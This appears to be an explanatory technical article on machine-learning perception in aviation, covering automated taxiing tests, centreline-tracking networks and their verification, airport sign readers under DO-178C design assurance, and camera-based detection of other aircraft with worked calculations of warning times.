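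Acubed lists a July 2025 headline about Airbus showing a modified King Air, a larger twin-engine aircraft, as part of its autonomous-flight work. Airbus wrote in June 2026 that it had since refocused its main development activities within a research organisation in Europe.

### Optimate moved the tests to a truck

Airbus UpNext returned to automatic taxiing with Optimate, a project launched in 2023 that put most of the equipment in an electric truck. The truck has two pilot seats, A350 controls and displays, and an engineer's station in the back. Its equipment includes lidar, external cameras, GPS and inertial sensors, according to Airbus (2024), and FlightGlobal adds radar and machine learning. The software is meant to keep an aircraft from leaving the taxiway, hitting something or crossing a runway in front of traffic. Airbus also planned a virtual assistant to interpret air traffic control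 clearances.

Testing with a truck means that mistakes at a real airport don't endanger an airliner. Aerospace America reports that at Charles de Gaulle in Paris, the crew pushed back from gates, followed controllers' instructions and joined the ground traffic under the call sign OPTI-1. Pierre Bizet, one of the truck's pilots, said that the software has to know positions on the ground to the centimetre, whereas metres are enough for avoiding collisions in flight. The truck is a limited substitute for an airliner in this respect because it has no 65-metre wingspan to steer past parked aircraft, and no main wheels more than 30 metres behind the nose that cut the corner in a turn. Software can simulate both, but the simulated parts can't physically hit an obstacle.

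Airbus's plans for the truck and the A350 changed. In May 2024, Airbus (2024) expected thousands of hours of truck tests and an automatic taxi demonstration on an A350-1000 by the end of that year. After the Paris tests, truck testing totaled 250 hours, and it was unclear whether the taxi software would move to the A350. Airbus declined to give Aerospace America any initial results or its criteria for success. By June 2026, truck testing had passed 400 hours, according to Euronews (2026).

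That same month, Airbus still described an automatic gate-to-gate mission on an A350 as the project's final step before it decided whether to develop a product. It also presented a Vision Landing Application at the VivaTech fair in Paris. Xataka's *Airbus está probando IA en una de las maniobras más delicadas* describes the presentation as an explanatory demonstration in which no aircraft landed. Airbus called the technology "far from commercial certification". It now presents the camera as an additional, independent source of position, which is closer to the camera's role in C2Land than in ATTOL, but still hopes to land aircraft at airstrips with no ground equipment or satellite signal.

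On 10 October, Comoglio (2026) reported in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* that Optimate had ended after three years and 500 hours on the tarmac. Those hours covered movement on the ground and do not confirm that the promised A350 mission took place.

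## Taxi guidance and reading airport signs

Unlike an aircraft on approach, a taxiing aircraft can stop. At 5 metres a second (about 10 knots), a light aircraft braking at 2 metres per second squared stops in about 6 metres. If the software loses the centreline, it can brake and hand control to the pilot, unless the aircraft is on a runway that another aircraft is about to use.

In other ways, taxiing is harder than landing. Landing software looks for one large object with little in the way, while a taxiing aircraft shares the pavement with other aircraft, fuel trucks and baggage carts. The painted lines branch and cross, and signs show where the aircraft is and where it needs clearance to go. NASA says garbled radio messages and heavy workloads can lead to collisions or runway incursions. According to Boeing (2025), ground operations, including taxiing, account for more than 10% of commercial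 aeroplane fatalities.

### How TaxiNet steers

The most studied taxi system is TaxiNet, an experimental network that Boeing developed for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The network estimates the aircraft's cross-track error and heading error from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. Cross-track error is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A hand-coded controller converts these errors into a steering angle. Boeing required the system to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

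Boeing's network has 24 layers, according to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). Some studies examine a much smaller network for the same task, also called TaxiNet. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, gave it three hidden layers with 32 units in total and shrank each image to 8 by 16 pixels, partly so that verification software could analyse the network quickly.

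Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the control law for the small network:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

Here p is the cross-track error in metres, θ is the heading error and φ is the steering angle. The paper gives no units for the angles, but only degrees produce plausible steering.

Suppose the aircraft is 5 metres to the right of the centreline and pointing 10° further to the right. The steering angle is then

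−0.74 × 5 − 0.44 × 10 = −8.1°,

or 8.1° to the left. Katz and colleagues model an aircraft with 5 metres between its front and back wheels, taxiing at 5 metres a second. At that steering angle it turns by about 8° a second. It drifts out to 5.7 metres before it starts to come back, gets within 1.5 metres of the centreline after about 11 seconds, and is within 10 centimetres after 20.

All this assumes that the network's estimates are correct. If it places the aircraft one metre too far to the right, the controller will settle the aircraft one metre left of the centreline. A constant heading error of 1° moves the aircraft 0.6 metres to one side, where the two terms in the control law cancel. An error of 2.5° would use up Boeing's whole allowance. Errors that vary randomly between images do less harm because the aircraft takes seconds to respond, so they mostly average out.

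### Failures in the simulator

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested Boeing's network in the X-Plane flight simulator. The Boeing members of the team gave the network to their colleagues at Berkeley without describing its training images, so the Berkeley researchers did not know where to expect weaknesses. They varied the clouds, the rain and the time of day, and started the aircraft up to 8 metres from the centreline and pointing up to 30° away from the centreline's direction. To pass, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

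The aircraft passed in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. These are not failure rates for ordinary taxiing, because a pilot would rarely engage the system so far out of line. But the starting positions were not impossible. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft passed every time. The network had caused all the failures. (Boeing's controller must also be quicker than the one in the example above, which would have missed the 10-second limit.)

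Guidance was consistently poor in the early morning, probably because of the dim light. The aircraft veered off completely between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and interrupts the centreline and edge markings.

The network's poor results on clear afternoons were harder to explain. It did badly between 2 and 3 p.m. but very well at noon, when the image was brightest. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic results disappeared. This experiment would be impossible on a real airfield, which is a good reason to test in a simulator first.

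They then retrained the network on new sets of simulated images, each the same size as the original set.

| Training images | Runs passed | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random mix of positions, times and weather | 82% | 3.9% |
| The same range, sampled more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

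The last version rarely left the runway at the intersection but still typically strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the researchers further trained the network that had the 82% pass rate, with intersection images added. Its pass rate fell to 73%, so fixing a known weakness can evidently cause new ones.

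The training images and the tests both came from the X-Plane simulator, so the results show only that the system improved in simulation. Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that Boeing never intended to deploy this prototype.

### Slowing down or stopping

Collins Aerospace took a different approach in the same DARPA programme and assumed that the network would sometimes be wrong. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes conventional software that estimates the aircraft's cross-track error separately and can override the network's control of the aircraft. It has three ways of making the estimate:

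- adding up the sideways speed measured by GPS, the preferred method;
- finding the centreline in the camera image with handwritten edge and pattern detection, for when GPS is unavailable or less accurate;
- adding up accelerations from inertial sensors, for when neither of the others works.

A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. Another program, the contingency manager, uses that estimate to issue one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The command depends on where the aircraft is now and where it would stop if it braked. Collins generated both programs from formal specifications, with a proof that the programs meet those specifications.

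The slow command is useful because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. An aircraft pointing 10° away from the centreline at 5 metres a second, braking gently at 1 metre per second squared, needs 12.5 metres to stop and moves 2.2 metres sideways. At half that speed, it needs 3.1 metres and moves about half a metre sideways. Slowing down also gives the network more images in which to recover, and avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

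A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image is out of distribution. Cofer uses this check to let the aircraft resume after a slow or halt command, so an error in it could set the aircraft moving again on a bad estimate.

GPS is probably accurate enough to monitor the network but not to replace it, because steering needs more accuracy than monitoring. The network has to hold the aircraft within 1.5 metres of a line, while the monitor only has to keep it on the pavement, and Katz and colleagues' runway extends 10 metres to either side. The GPS estimate also drifts. A steady error of 0.05 metres a second in the sideways speed adds up to 3 metres in a minute, so the software uses the camera estimate to correct the GPS position. At an intersection without a visible centreline, the network and the handwritten detector could fail together while the GPS position is also uncorrected.

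To demonstrate the monitors, Cofer's team deliberately used badly trained networks. One network, trained only on morning images, had to steer at 4 p.m., and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened both times to keep the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace says the demonstration used Boeing's taxi platform and a simulated defect. Neither Cofer nor Collins specifies whether a real aircraft moved, but the exact clock times suggest a simulator. The demonstration shows that the design can work, but Cofer gives no figures for missed interventions or needless stops, so its reliability is unclear.

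### A guarantee about generated images

Simulated runs can find failures but cannot rule them out. Katz and colleagues tried to prove that the small network would never steer the aircraft off the runway, whatever image it received. Such a proof cannot cover every possible image, because no network steers correctly from random pixels. It would have to be limited to images that look like a runway, and nobody can write down a definition that covers them all.

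The researchers replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates runway images from four inputs: the aircraft's cross-track error, its heading error and two numbers that represent other variation, such as how visible the next centreline dash is. They trained this network on 10,000 X-Plane images and connected its output to the steering network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, few enough for existing verification tools.

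The proof then proceeds in steps:

1. Divide all the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
2. For each cell, calculate the smallest and largest steering angles that the network could command for any image the generator can draw there.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next.
4. Mark a cell as safe if no chain of such moves leads off the runway.

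The calculation rounds outwards, so it includes some moves that the aircraft could not make. A cell marked safe is therefore safe within the model, but the others may or may not be safe. Katz and colleagues obtained the guarantee for any starting position on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. The undecided cells had the aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, probably with no room to turn. The researchers also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, within 10° of the right heading, reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

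This proof is a much stronger result than any number of successful runs, but it applies only to the generator's images, which came from a single 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway. It does not cover runway intersections or changes of weather, so the network could fail at an intersection without contradicting the proof. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

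The generator does not fully reproduce its training images either. Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one the generator could produce, and the worst match had the runway's edge line at a slightly different angle. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the range. The narrower range was reasonable because the flaws came from the generator, but it means the researchers chose which images the proof had to cover.

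A real airport adds rain on the lens, new paint, skid marks and parked equipment. The equations of motion leave out crosswind, tyre slip and any delay in the steering. Extending the guarantee to an actual taxiway would require showing that every image the camera can record there is close enough to one the generator can produce, and that the network steers correctly despite the remaining difference.

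*SAVER* (2024) shows how much the results depend on the assumed images. It applies the same control law on the same simulated runway but adds random noise to every pixel. As in the example above, the aircraft starts 5 metres to one side and 10° off its heading. With perfect estimates it would be within 10 centimetres of the centreline after 100 metres, but with noisy images it could not get within 1 metre with 90% likelihood.

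Boeing's larger network has so far required a coarser analysis. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) sorts the network's estimates into a few bins and models the taxiing aircraft as a Markov chain, which moves between states with set probabilities. It then calculates the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway or turns too far. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses five bins for position and three for heading. It counts any heading within about 11.7° of the centreline as straight, although an aircraft 11° off at 5 metres a second moves sideways by almost a metre every second. Such a model also needs realistic error probabilities. A model that draws a new error at every step, as Daedalean's simulated approaches did, will underestimate the danger of a lasting error, such as one caused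 by a shadow.

### Boeing's tests on a real aircraft

In 2025, Boeing tested automatic taxiing on a single-engine Cessna Caravan at NASA's Moffett Field in California. A pilot and a flight test director from Boeing were on board with two engineers. Engineers in a trailer transcribed taxi instructions from air traffic control and sent them to the aircraft as text and maps. The crew accepted each instruction, then either taxied by hand or let the system do it. NASA reports that the aircraft followed the instructions to the runway without further input from the pilot.

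Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* describes this system as based on machine learning and places the tests within a joint project with EASA. Boeing does not call the system TaxiNet. Its account of the project describes a learned subsystem that detects and classifies objects and markings, and a control subsystem that operates the nosewheel steering, thrust and brakes under pilot oversight.

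The test covered only part of the full concept. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA discusses autonomous operations in new artificial intelligence paper*, the aircraft would receive its clearance by ordinary radio, read it back, plan a route and watch for obstacles. At Moffett Field, people transcribed the clearance, and Boeing digitally recreated normal airport activity because the airfield was too orderly. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the system can avoid real vehicles.

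Boeing has not published how far the Caravan strayed from the centreline, how many runs it made or how often the pilots took over. Airbus gave no such figures for ATTOL's taxi runs either. The detailed numbers on centreline tracking in this section all come from simulated images. Research on TaxiNet has continued in simulation, including in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025).

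### Reading signs at level D

An aircraft can follow a centreline perfectly and still cross a runway without permission. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel designed a hypothetical sign reader and examined whether it could satisfy DO-178C, the existing software standard. Their basic version reads signs aloud to the pilot and needs only DAL D.

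The network searches a 128-by-128-pixel image for red mandatory signs and yellow information signs. It draws a box around each one, and ordinary text-recognition software reads the text inside. At level D, developers need not verify the software's internal design, which removes most of the difficulties with neural networks. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the training images as part of the requirements, with people reviewing them as they would written requirements, and conclude that such a system can meet all the level D objectives.

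The developers trained and tested the network with 500 images from the FlightGear simulator, showing four US airports, and about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. Average precision on the synthetic and real test images combined was above 99%, against a requirement of 95%. They give no separate figure for the real frames. They fixed the causes of each failure and repeated training and testing until the network passed, so the test images influenced the network.

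Dmitriev and colleagues define precision as the number of correctly detected signs divided by the number of signs present, which most researchers would call recall. Reporting a sign that isn't there doesn't lower this score, though separate tests with abnormal images included some without signs. A detection counts as correct if the colour class is right and the box overlaps the sign by more than half. The 99% therefore doesn't measure whether the system reads the text correctly, and a system that announced 4L as 4R could still achieve it.

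The system must recognise signs up to 75 metres away and up to 20° to either side. If 128 pixels cover that 40° view, a one-metre-high sign at 75 metres is about 2 pixels tall. But the network only has to recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels tall, and a sign reaches 10 pixels at about 18 metres. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the requirement figures arbitrarily for a case study, but a real product would need a higher-resolution image or a narrower view.

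### Two different networks for level C

In their later paper, Dmitriev and colleagues upgraded the design to the DAL C version, which can brake automatically. They added a second network and a monitor that compares the two networks' outputs. If the networks identify different types of sign, or their bounding boxes overlap too little, the monitor marks the output as invalid. This allows each network to stay at DAL D while the whole system meets DAL C.

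The argument depends on the networks failing differently, so the researchers made them as unlike as they could.

| | Original network | Added network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds signs in one pass | Faster R-CNN, which proposes locations and then examines them |
| Main part | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Training images | FlightGear | X-Plane |

Different people developed the two networks, and the requirements also call for them to run on different hardware. The added network had an average precision of 100% on its test images. Of the 23 level C objectives the researchers analysed, the design met 14 directly and 4 through tests of the networks alone. Nobody knows how to check the other 5 in a neural network, including tracing the network to its requirements and measuring test coverage, so the researchers justified them by the use of two networks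 and a monitor.

The monitor divides the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and accepts any result of at least 0.32. This threshold is fairly tolerant. Two boxes of the same size can be half a width apart and still pass, although the text reader would then receive only half of the sign if only one box was correct. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not to achieve a particular error rate. They report a mean overlap of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.54, but values between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above 0.47, so at least one figure is wrong.

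If each network failed on one image in 100 and the failures were independent, both would fail on one in 10,000. If one network also failed on a tenth of the images where the other failed, both would fail on one in 1,000. Dmitriev and colleagues measured how much the boxes overlapped on the FlightGear test images, but they did not report how often both networks were wrong on the same image. That rate is needed to estimate how much a second network reduces failures.

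The two networks are likely to share some failures. Their training sets follow the same written requirements, which name three airports and certain kinds of weather, so a condition missing from the requirements is missing from both sets. Both sets also consist of synthetic images. In operation, the networks would receive images from a single camera, so glare or a dirty lens would affect both.

The comparison also cannot reveal the error when both networks miss a sign, because there are no boxes to compare. This is the most dangerous failure for a system meant to brake at a "do not enter" sign. Late detection is also likely because the data requirements cover only signs between 10 and 16 metres away. At 20 knots, an aircraft braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 26 metres to stop, and the half-second the system may take to detect a sign adds another 5 metres.

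In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) cite the sign reader as a demonstration that learned systems can fit conventional development standards up to level C. They consider standard verification methods insufficient above that level.

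## Detecting other aircraft

An aircraft a few kilometres away takes up even less of a camera image than an airport sign, and no database lists its position. Airliners' collision-avoidance equipment (TCAS) relies on transponders, and many aircraft also broadcast their satellite-derived position through ADS-B. Neither system detects gliders and old light aircraft that transmit nothing, or birds and many paragliders, balloons and drones. Daedalean, in an account reprinted in Future Transport News' *A Deep Dive into Leonardo's Tests of Daedalean's OmniX*, writes that up to 80% of air traffic in some countries doesn't use ADS-B. The company sells cameras, so it has a reason to pick the most extreme countries, but some aircraft do fly without ADS-B.

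Pilots have to fill this gap by eye. US rules require them to stay "well clear" of other aircraft but set no minimum distance.

### How often pilots see other aircraft

Recent measurements come from *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) by ASSURE, a university research alliance funded by the FAA. ASSURE's copy of the results is still labeled "pending FAA review". Researchers at Mississippi State University put eye-tracking glasses on pilots from a flight school and sent a second aircraft past them, usually about 500 feet lower. A researcher on board pressed a button when the pilot called out the other aircraft. A safety pilot in the right seat watched a traffic display and could break off the encounter.

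| Encounter | Seen | Average distance when seen (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking an aeroplane | 55 of 60 | 1.35 |
| Overtaking a helicopter | 15 of 33 | 0.77 |
| Helicopter, left crossing | 8 of 11 | 0.73 |
| Helicopter, right crossing | 4 of 11 | 1.02 |
| Helicopter, head-on | 6 of 24 | 0.45 |

The pilots missed three out of four helicopters coming straight at them. If the two aircraft closed at 200 knots, the pilots who saw the helicopter had an average of about eight seconds before the aircraft would have met. The difference between left and right crossings could easily be due to chance because there were only 11 of each.

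The pilots did much better at spotting aeroplanes, but they were flying only 35 to 60 knots faster than the aeroplanes they were overtaking and had a minute or two to look. Even so, three of the five aeroplanes they missed passed within 500 feet horizontally, the industry's threshold for a near mid-air collision.

Closing speed matters this much because spotting an aircraft is partly luck. ASSURE models it with a rate of visual acquisition that depends on the pilot's attentiveness β, the visible area A of the other aircraft and its distance r. In clear air, the usual form of such a model is

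λ = βA / r².

If the distance shrinks at a steady speed v, adding up the rate over the whole approach gives the probability that the pilot has seen the other aircraft by the time it is at distance r:

P = 1 − exp(−βA / (vr)).

If a pilot has a 90% chance of seeing an aircraft by a certain distance when closing at 50 knots, the chance falls to 44% at 200 knots. It is lower still if the aircraft has a small frontal area.

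These results may not carry over exactly to other pilots. Many of the participants were students, and eye tracking showed that pilots with fewer hours searched a narrower part of the view. On the other hand, the participants were wearing special glasses and calling out traffic, so they were probably looking harder than pilots on an ordinary flight, even though they didn't know the real purpose of the test until afterwards.

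### From camera image to traffic display

Daedalean's traffic detector is the main example in the company's second joint project with EASA, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the detector as an addition to existing traffic equipment, not a replacement. It limits the detector's use to daylight VMC, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, and to at least 300 feet above the ground.

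The division of labour resembles the VLS. A network looks at single images, and conventional software does the rest:

1. The camera takes a 12-megapixel image. Software masks out any part of the aircraft itself, evens out the colour channels and cuts the image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels.
2. A convolutional network searches each tile. It draws a box around each flying object and gives a confidence for each category, such as fixed-wing aircraft, rotorcraft, drone or no object.
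3. The tracker links boxes from successive images into tracks, and confirms and drops them much as the VLS tracker does.
4. About once a second, the system sends out each track's category, relative position, size, time to collision and uncertainties, with a small picture of the object.

The tiles keep the camera's full resolution, which the detector needs because distant aircraft cover few pixels. PilotEye, the cockpit product that Avidyne and Daedalean built on this system, has a forward camera with a 60° field of view. If that view fills an image 4,290 pixels wide, a Cessna 172 approaching head-on from 3.2 kilometres away spans about 14 pixels from wingtip to wingtip. Its fuselage is two or three pixels high, and its wings are less than one pixel thick. Cima and colleagues show an image in which a helicopter occupies one of 12 million pixels.

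The software can determine an object's bearing precisely, because each pixel in this example covers about 0.014°. Distance is much harder to estimate, for the same reason that the VLS needs the width of the runway. The simplest method is to assume a real size based on the object's category and compare it with the apparent size. An error of one pixel in 14 then changes the Cessna's estimated distance by about 230 metres. If the software assumes an 11-metre wingspan for an ultralight that actually has an 8-metre one, it places an aircraft 3.2 kilometres away at 4.4 kilometres.

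Time to collision does not require the size. If θ is the object's apparent width and the distance is shrinking steadily, then

time to collision = θ / (rate at which θ grows).

But the Cessna's 14 pixels grow by only about half a pixel a second when the collision is 26 seconds away, so the software needs several seconds of images before the estimate is useful. An object on a collision course also stays at the same bearing, and people find it hard to notice a small dot that doesn't move. A detector that examines single images can find it without movement, which is one of the better arguments for this design.

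### Missed aircraft and false alarms

As with runways, lowering the confidence threshold helps the detector find more aircraft, but it also mistakes more specks, clouds and distant cars for aircraft. Cima and colleagues consider a missed aircraft potentially the worse error because it can lead to a collision. Their public version gives no measured rate for either error and leaves out the tracker analysis for confidentiality.

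Detecting other aircraft requires a very low rate of false detections. A 4,290-by-2,800-pixel image has to be split into 54 tiles, so three cameras each taking six images a second would give the network about 3.5 million tiles an hour, nearly all of them empty. A rate of one false detection per million tiles would still produce three or four an hour.

The tracker removes most random errors but not consistent ones, and Daedalean's network consistently mistook traffic cones for helicopters. The system suppresses its output below 300 feet, partly so that traffic on the ground doesn't set off alerts during take-off and landing. Cima and colleagues classify a failure of this suppression as major.

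The small picture sent with each track lets the pilot dismiss a traffic cone at a glance. When the network misses an aircraft, there is no picture to check, and the display looks the same as it would if the sky were empty. Cima and colleagues suggest showing where in the image the network's confidence came closest to the threshold, which could help an engineer after the flight but would be hard for a pilot to use during it.

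Traffic detection also has no obvious monitor. Collins could check the taxi network against GPS and stop the aircraft when the two disagreed. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and a monitor that checks for missed aircraft would have to find them itself, so it would be about as complex as the detector. Cima and colleagues conclude that it is usually better to put that effort into the detector. The system can at least check whether conditions are suitable, but it has to check different parts of the image separately, because an image with good contrast overall may contain a dark hillside that hides a dark helicopter.

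### Why aircraft are harder to test on than runways

Acubed could label its runway images automatically because the runway's position is known on every approach. For traffic detection, an hour of ordinary flying may include no other aircraft close enough to matter, and there is no record of the position of a nearby glider without a transponder. If a labeller misses an aircraft and marks the image as empty, the detector is scored as raising a false alarm if it finds the aircraft and as correct if it misses it.

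Developers therefore stage encounters with a second aircraft. Aerospace Testing International reported in 2023 that Daedalean had collected about 500 hours of video in this way, with 1.2 million images from 7,000 encounters. People then identified the aircraft in the images. The number of encounters is a better measure of the collection than the number of images, because images taken a sixth of a second apart are nearly identical. Each encounter has one aircraft type, one paint scheme, one kind of light and usually one kind of background.

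Staging makes the tests less realistic in two ways. The pilots keep a safe height difference, so the camera rarely has the view it would have just before a real collision. Both aircraft also usually carry transponders and are whichever types the company could rent, while the detector is meant for targets that are hard to arrange, such as a white glider seen edge-on against a cloud.

Measuring false alarms requires many hours of flying over varied terrain with no planned encounters. A campaign designed for this is inefficient for measuring how well a system detects other aircraft, and vice versa.

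### Leonardo's two helicopters

The most detailed published trial took place at Leonardo's PZL-Świdnik plant in Poland. According to FLYING's *Leonardo Tests AI-Enabled Visual Awareness System for Rotorcraft*, it ran from July to September 2023 as part of a year-long project with a European research grant. Leonardo's engineers fitted OmniX, Daedalean's evaluation kit, to an SW4 helicopter and an optionally piloted SW4 Solo, with the cameras in a steel housing on the nose. The system was only advisory, and a flight test engineer beside the pilot watched its results on a tablet.

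The two helicopters flew three kinds of encounter in daylight VMC:

- Head-on, with one at 3,000 feet and the other at 3,500. One helicopter was mostly white and the other black, and they swapped places so that each appeared against both sky and ground.
- Crossing from left to right, about 500 feet apart in height.
- Following, at distances of roughly 0.45, 0.75 and 1.1 nautical miles, with a height difference of 1,500 to 3,000 feet.

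Daedalean reports that the system detected the other aircraft in more than 90% of over 50 encounters. It typically recognised the other helicopter as far away as 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 kilometres) in the head-on tests, and it recognised a few crossing helicopters at three miles. Most objects within 2.5 miles were detected in less than two seconds. Detection was never a problem against the sky. Against the ground, it was usually reliable but depended on the light and the helicopter's angle and colour. Tracking was continuous in the tests where one helicopter followed the other. This is the least surprising result, because the system has hundreds of chances to detect a helicopter that stays at the same distance for minutes.

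The whole project took about 40 flight hours, including preparation. It also covered OmniX's navigation and landing functions, so the traffic tests took up only part of those hours.

Leonardo flew the tests and called the results "outstanding", but the detailed figures come from Daedalean's article. Warwick's *Leonardo Flight Tests Daedalean’s AI-Based Visual Awareness System* also gives the range as 2.5 nautical miles. That figure is uncertain because Daedalean took the distances in the head-on tests from OmniX itself, and distance is the least certain thing a camera can measure. If OmniX overestimated it by 20%, the real range was 2.1 nautical miles. A GPS log from each helicopter would show the actual distance, but Daedalean's article doesn't compare OmniX's estimates with GPS data.

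The 90% is also hard to interpret. Daedalean does not define when an encounter began or how early a detection had to come to count. Detecting a helicopter at half a mile might count as a success but come too late to help a pilot. The article doesn't give the number of false alarms, so readers can't tell how the company balanced them against misses. Two years earlier, in Future Transport News' *Daedalean’s Visual Traffic Detection System in Work* (2021), the company claimed to track more than 95% of intruders. The lower figure in Poland doesn't mean the system got worse, because helicopters are small from the front and about 50 encounters are too few to distinguish 90% from 95%.

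The camera is probably better than a student pilot at this task, because its 90% is far above the 33 of 79 helicopters that ASSURE's pilots saw. But the helicopters, backgrounds and distances differed, and Daedalean's engineers could set up the system knowing what it would meet. A fair test, which Daedalean had the equipment to run, would carry the camera in the same aircraft as pilots who don't know what is coming and compare whether the camera or the pilots detected each intruder first.

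### The Eclipse and Moog flights

Eclipse Aerospace put two Daedalean cameras on its 550 test aircraft, a light twin-engine jet, and flew it near Albuquerque. Eclipse wanted to know whether the system could spot traffic, identify the right runway and notice vehicles or aircraft on it at small airports without a control tower. The company's announcement, which Future Transport News reprinted, describes the start of the trials and gives no results, so these flights show little beyond a manufacturer's interest.

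A jet is still a useful test case because it approaches other aircraft faster, leaving less warning time. A jet at 250 knots and a Cessna at 120 knots, flying head-on, would close a 3.2-kilometre gap in 17 seconds.

Moog, which makes cockpit displays and autopilots under the name Genesys, tested the system on a Bell OH-58 helicopter. In February 2024 it announced successful flights with OmniX (Moog, 2024). In June 2025, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* described a later, more ambitious set of flights, largely from Daedalean's point of view. Daedalean's system worked out the helicopter's position by recognising features on the ground, and Moog's flight management system used that position for closed-loop navigation without GPS.

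The Leonardo tests give some idea of how that navigation works. The helicopter first flew survey flights, and its computer recorded hundreds of thousands of landscape features with their GPS coordinates. Later, the computer compared the view from a downward-facing camera with this record. Accuracy fell slowly when the helicopter left the surveyed area and recovered as soon as it returned. The system can navigate without GPS in flight, but it depends on an earlier GPS survey of the same ground.

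Traffic detection was also on board during the Moog flights, but AIN does not report that it steered the helicopter or how many aircraft it found. The closed loop is evidence about navigation, not a test of automatic traffic avoidance.

### Whether the warning comes early enough

Aerospace Testing International gives PilotEye's range for a Cessna 172 as two miles, or 3.2 kilometres, without saying who measured it. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other, each at 120 knots. They close at 240 knots, or 123 metres a second, so the time to collision is

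3,200 / 123 ≈ 26 seconds.

The pilot needs much of that time to react. FAA guidance on collision avoidance has long used 12.5 seconds as the time from seeing an object to the aircraft changing course. The pilot spends about five of those seconds realising that the paths will meet and four deciding which way to turn. ASSURE's standard simulation uses a 12-second delay, followed by a turn at 3° a second.

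With those assumptions, the pilot starts to turn when the other aircraft is 1.7 kilometres away, and the two pass about 300 metres (1,000 feet) apart. That is twice the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision, but only half of the 2,000 feet that the industry uses for "well clear". The warning is therefore early enough to avoid a near mid-air collision, but with little margin. If the tracker takes two seconds to confirm the target, the aircraft pass about 230 metres apart.

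At the average distance at which ASSURE's pilots saw head-on helicopters, a pilot without the system would have less than seven seconds before the collision and would still be working out what the object was.

The 12-second figure may be wrong for a pilot with a display. The system has already recognised the object as an aircraft and estimated the time to collision, which could save several seconds. But the pilot first has to notice the alert, look down, read the bearing and look up again to search the sky. Many pilots will want to see the aircraft before turning, and at 3.2 kilometres they may not be able to. Nobody measured how long pilots with a display took to respond in the Leonardo, Eclipse or Moog trials.

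Pilots have less time to avoid other targets. In the jet example above, the pilot has about five seconds left after a 12-second delay, enough for a turn of some 14° that moves the aircraft roughly 80 metres sideways. PilotEye detects a 9-kilogram drone at only "a few hundred yards", and an aircraft at 120 knots would reach even a hovering drone 300 yards away in under five seconds. An advisory display therefore does not give a pilot enough time to avoid a small drone, so the drone has to avoid the aircraft.

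### Advice compared with automatic avoidance

Cima and colleagues classify the traffic system's failures for both roles and separate cases with another aircraft on a collision course ("threat" in the table) from those without one.

| Failure | Advising a pilot | Avoiding traffic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Detection stops, with a warning, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Detection stops, with a warning, threat | Minor | Hazardous |
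| Detection stops, without a warning, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Detection stops, without a warning, threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong traffic information, with a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong traffic information, without a warning, no threat | Major | Catastrophic |
| Wrong traffic information, without a warning, threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

The advisory column has more severe classes than the one for the VLS, where nothing was worse than major. A pilot with a bad landing display can look up and see the runway, but may well not see an aircraft that the traffic display has missed. Even these classes assume that the crew stay as alert to traffic as they would without the system. In the automatic role, a false target can also be catastrophic, because the aircraft might dive to avoid it when close to the ground.

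The table has no separate row for the most likely failure, in which the system works normally but misses one aircraft. Such a miss could count as wrong information without a warning, which is hazardous if that aircraft is a threat. On a light single-engine aircraft, a hazardous failure is allowed at most once in 100,000 flight hours. A system that misses one aircraft in ten would meet that limit only if a threat turned up no more than once in 10,000 hours. The fault trees might show how Daedalean deals with this, but the company left them out of the public version.

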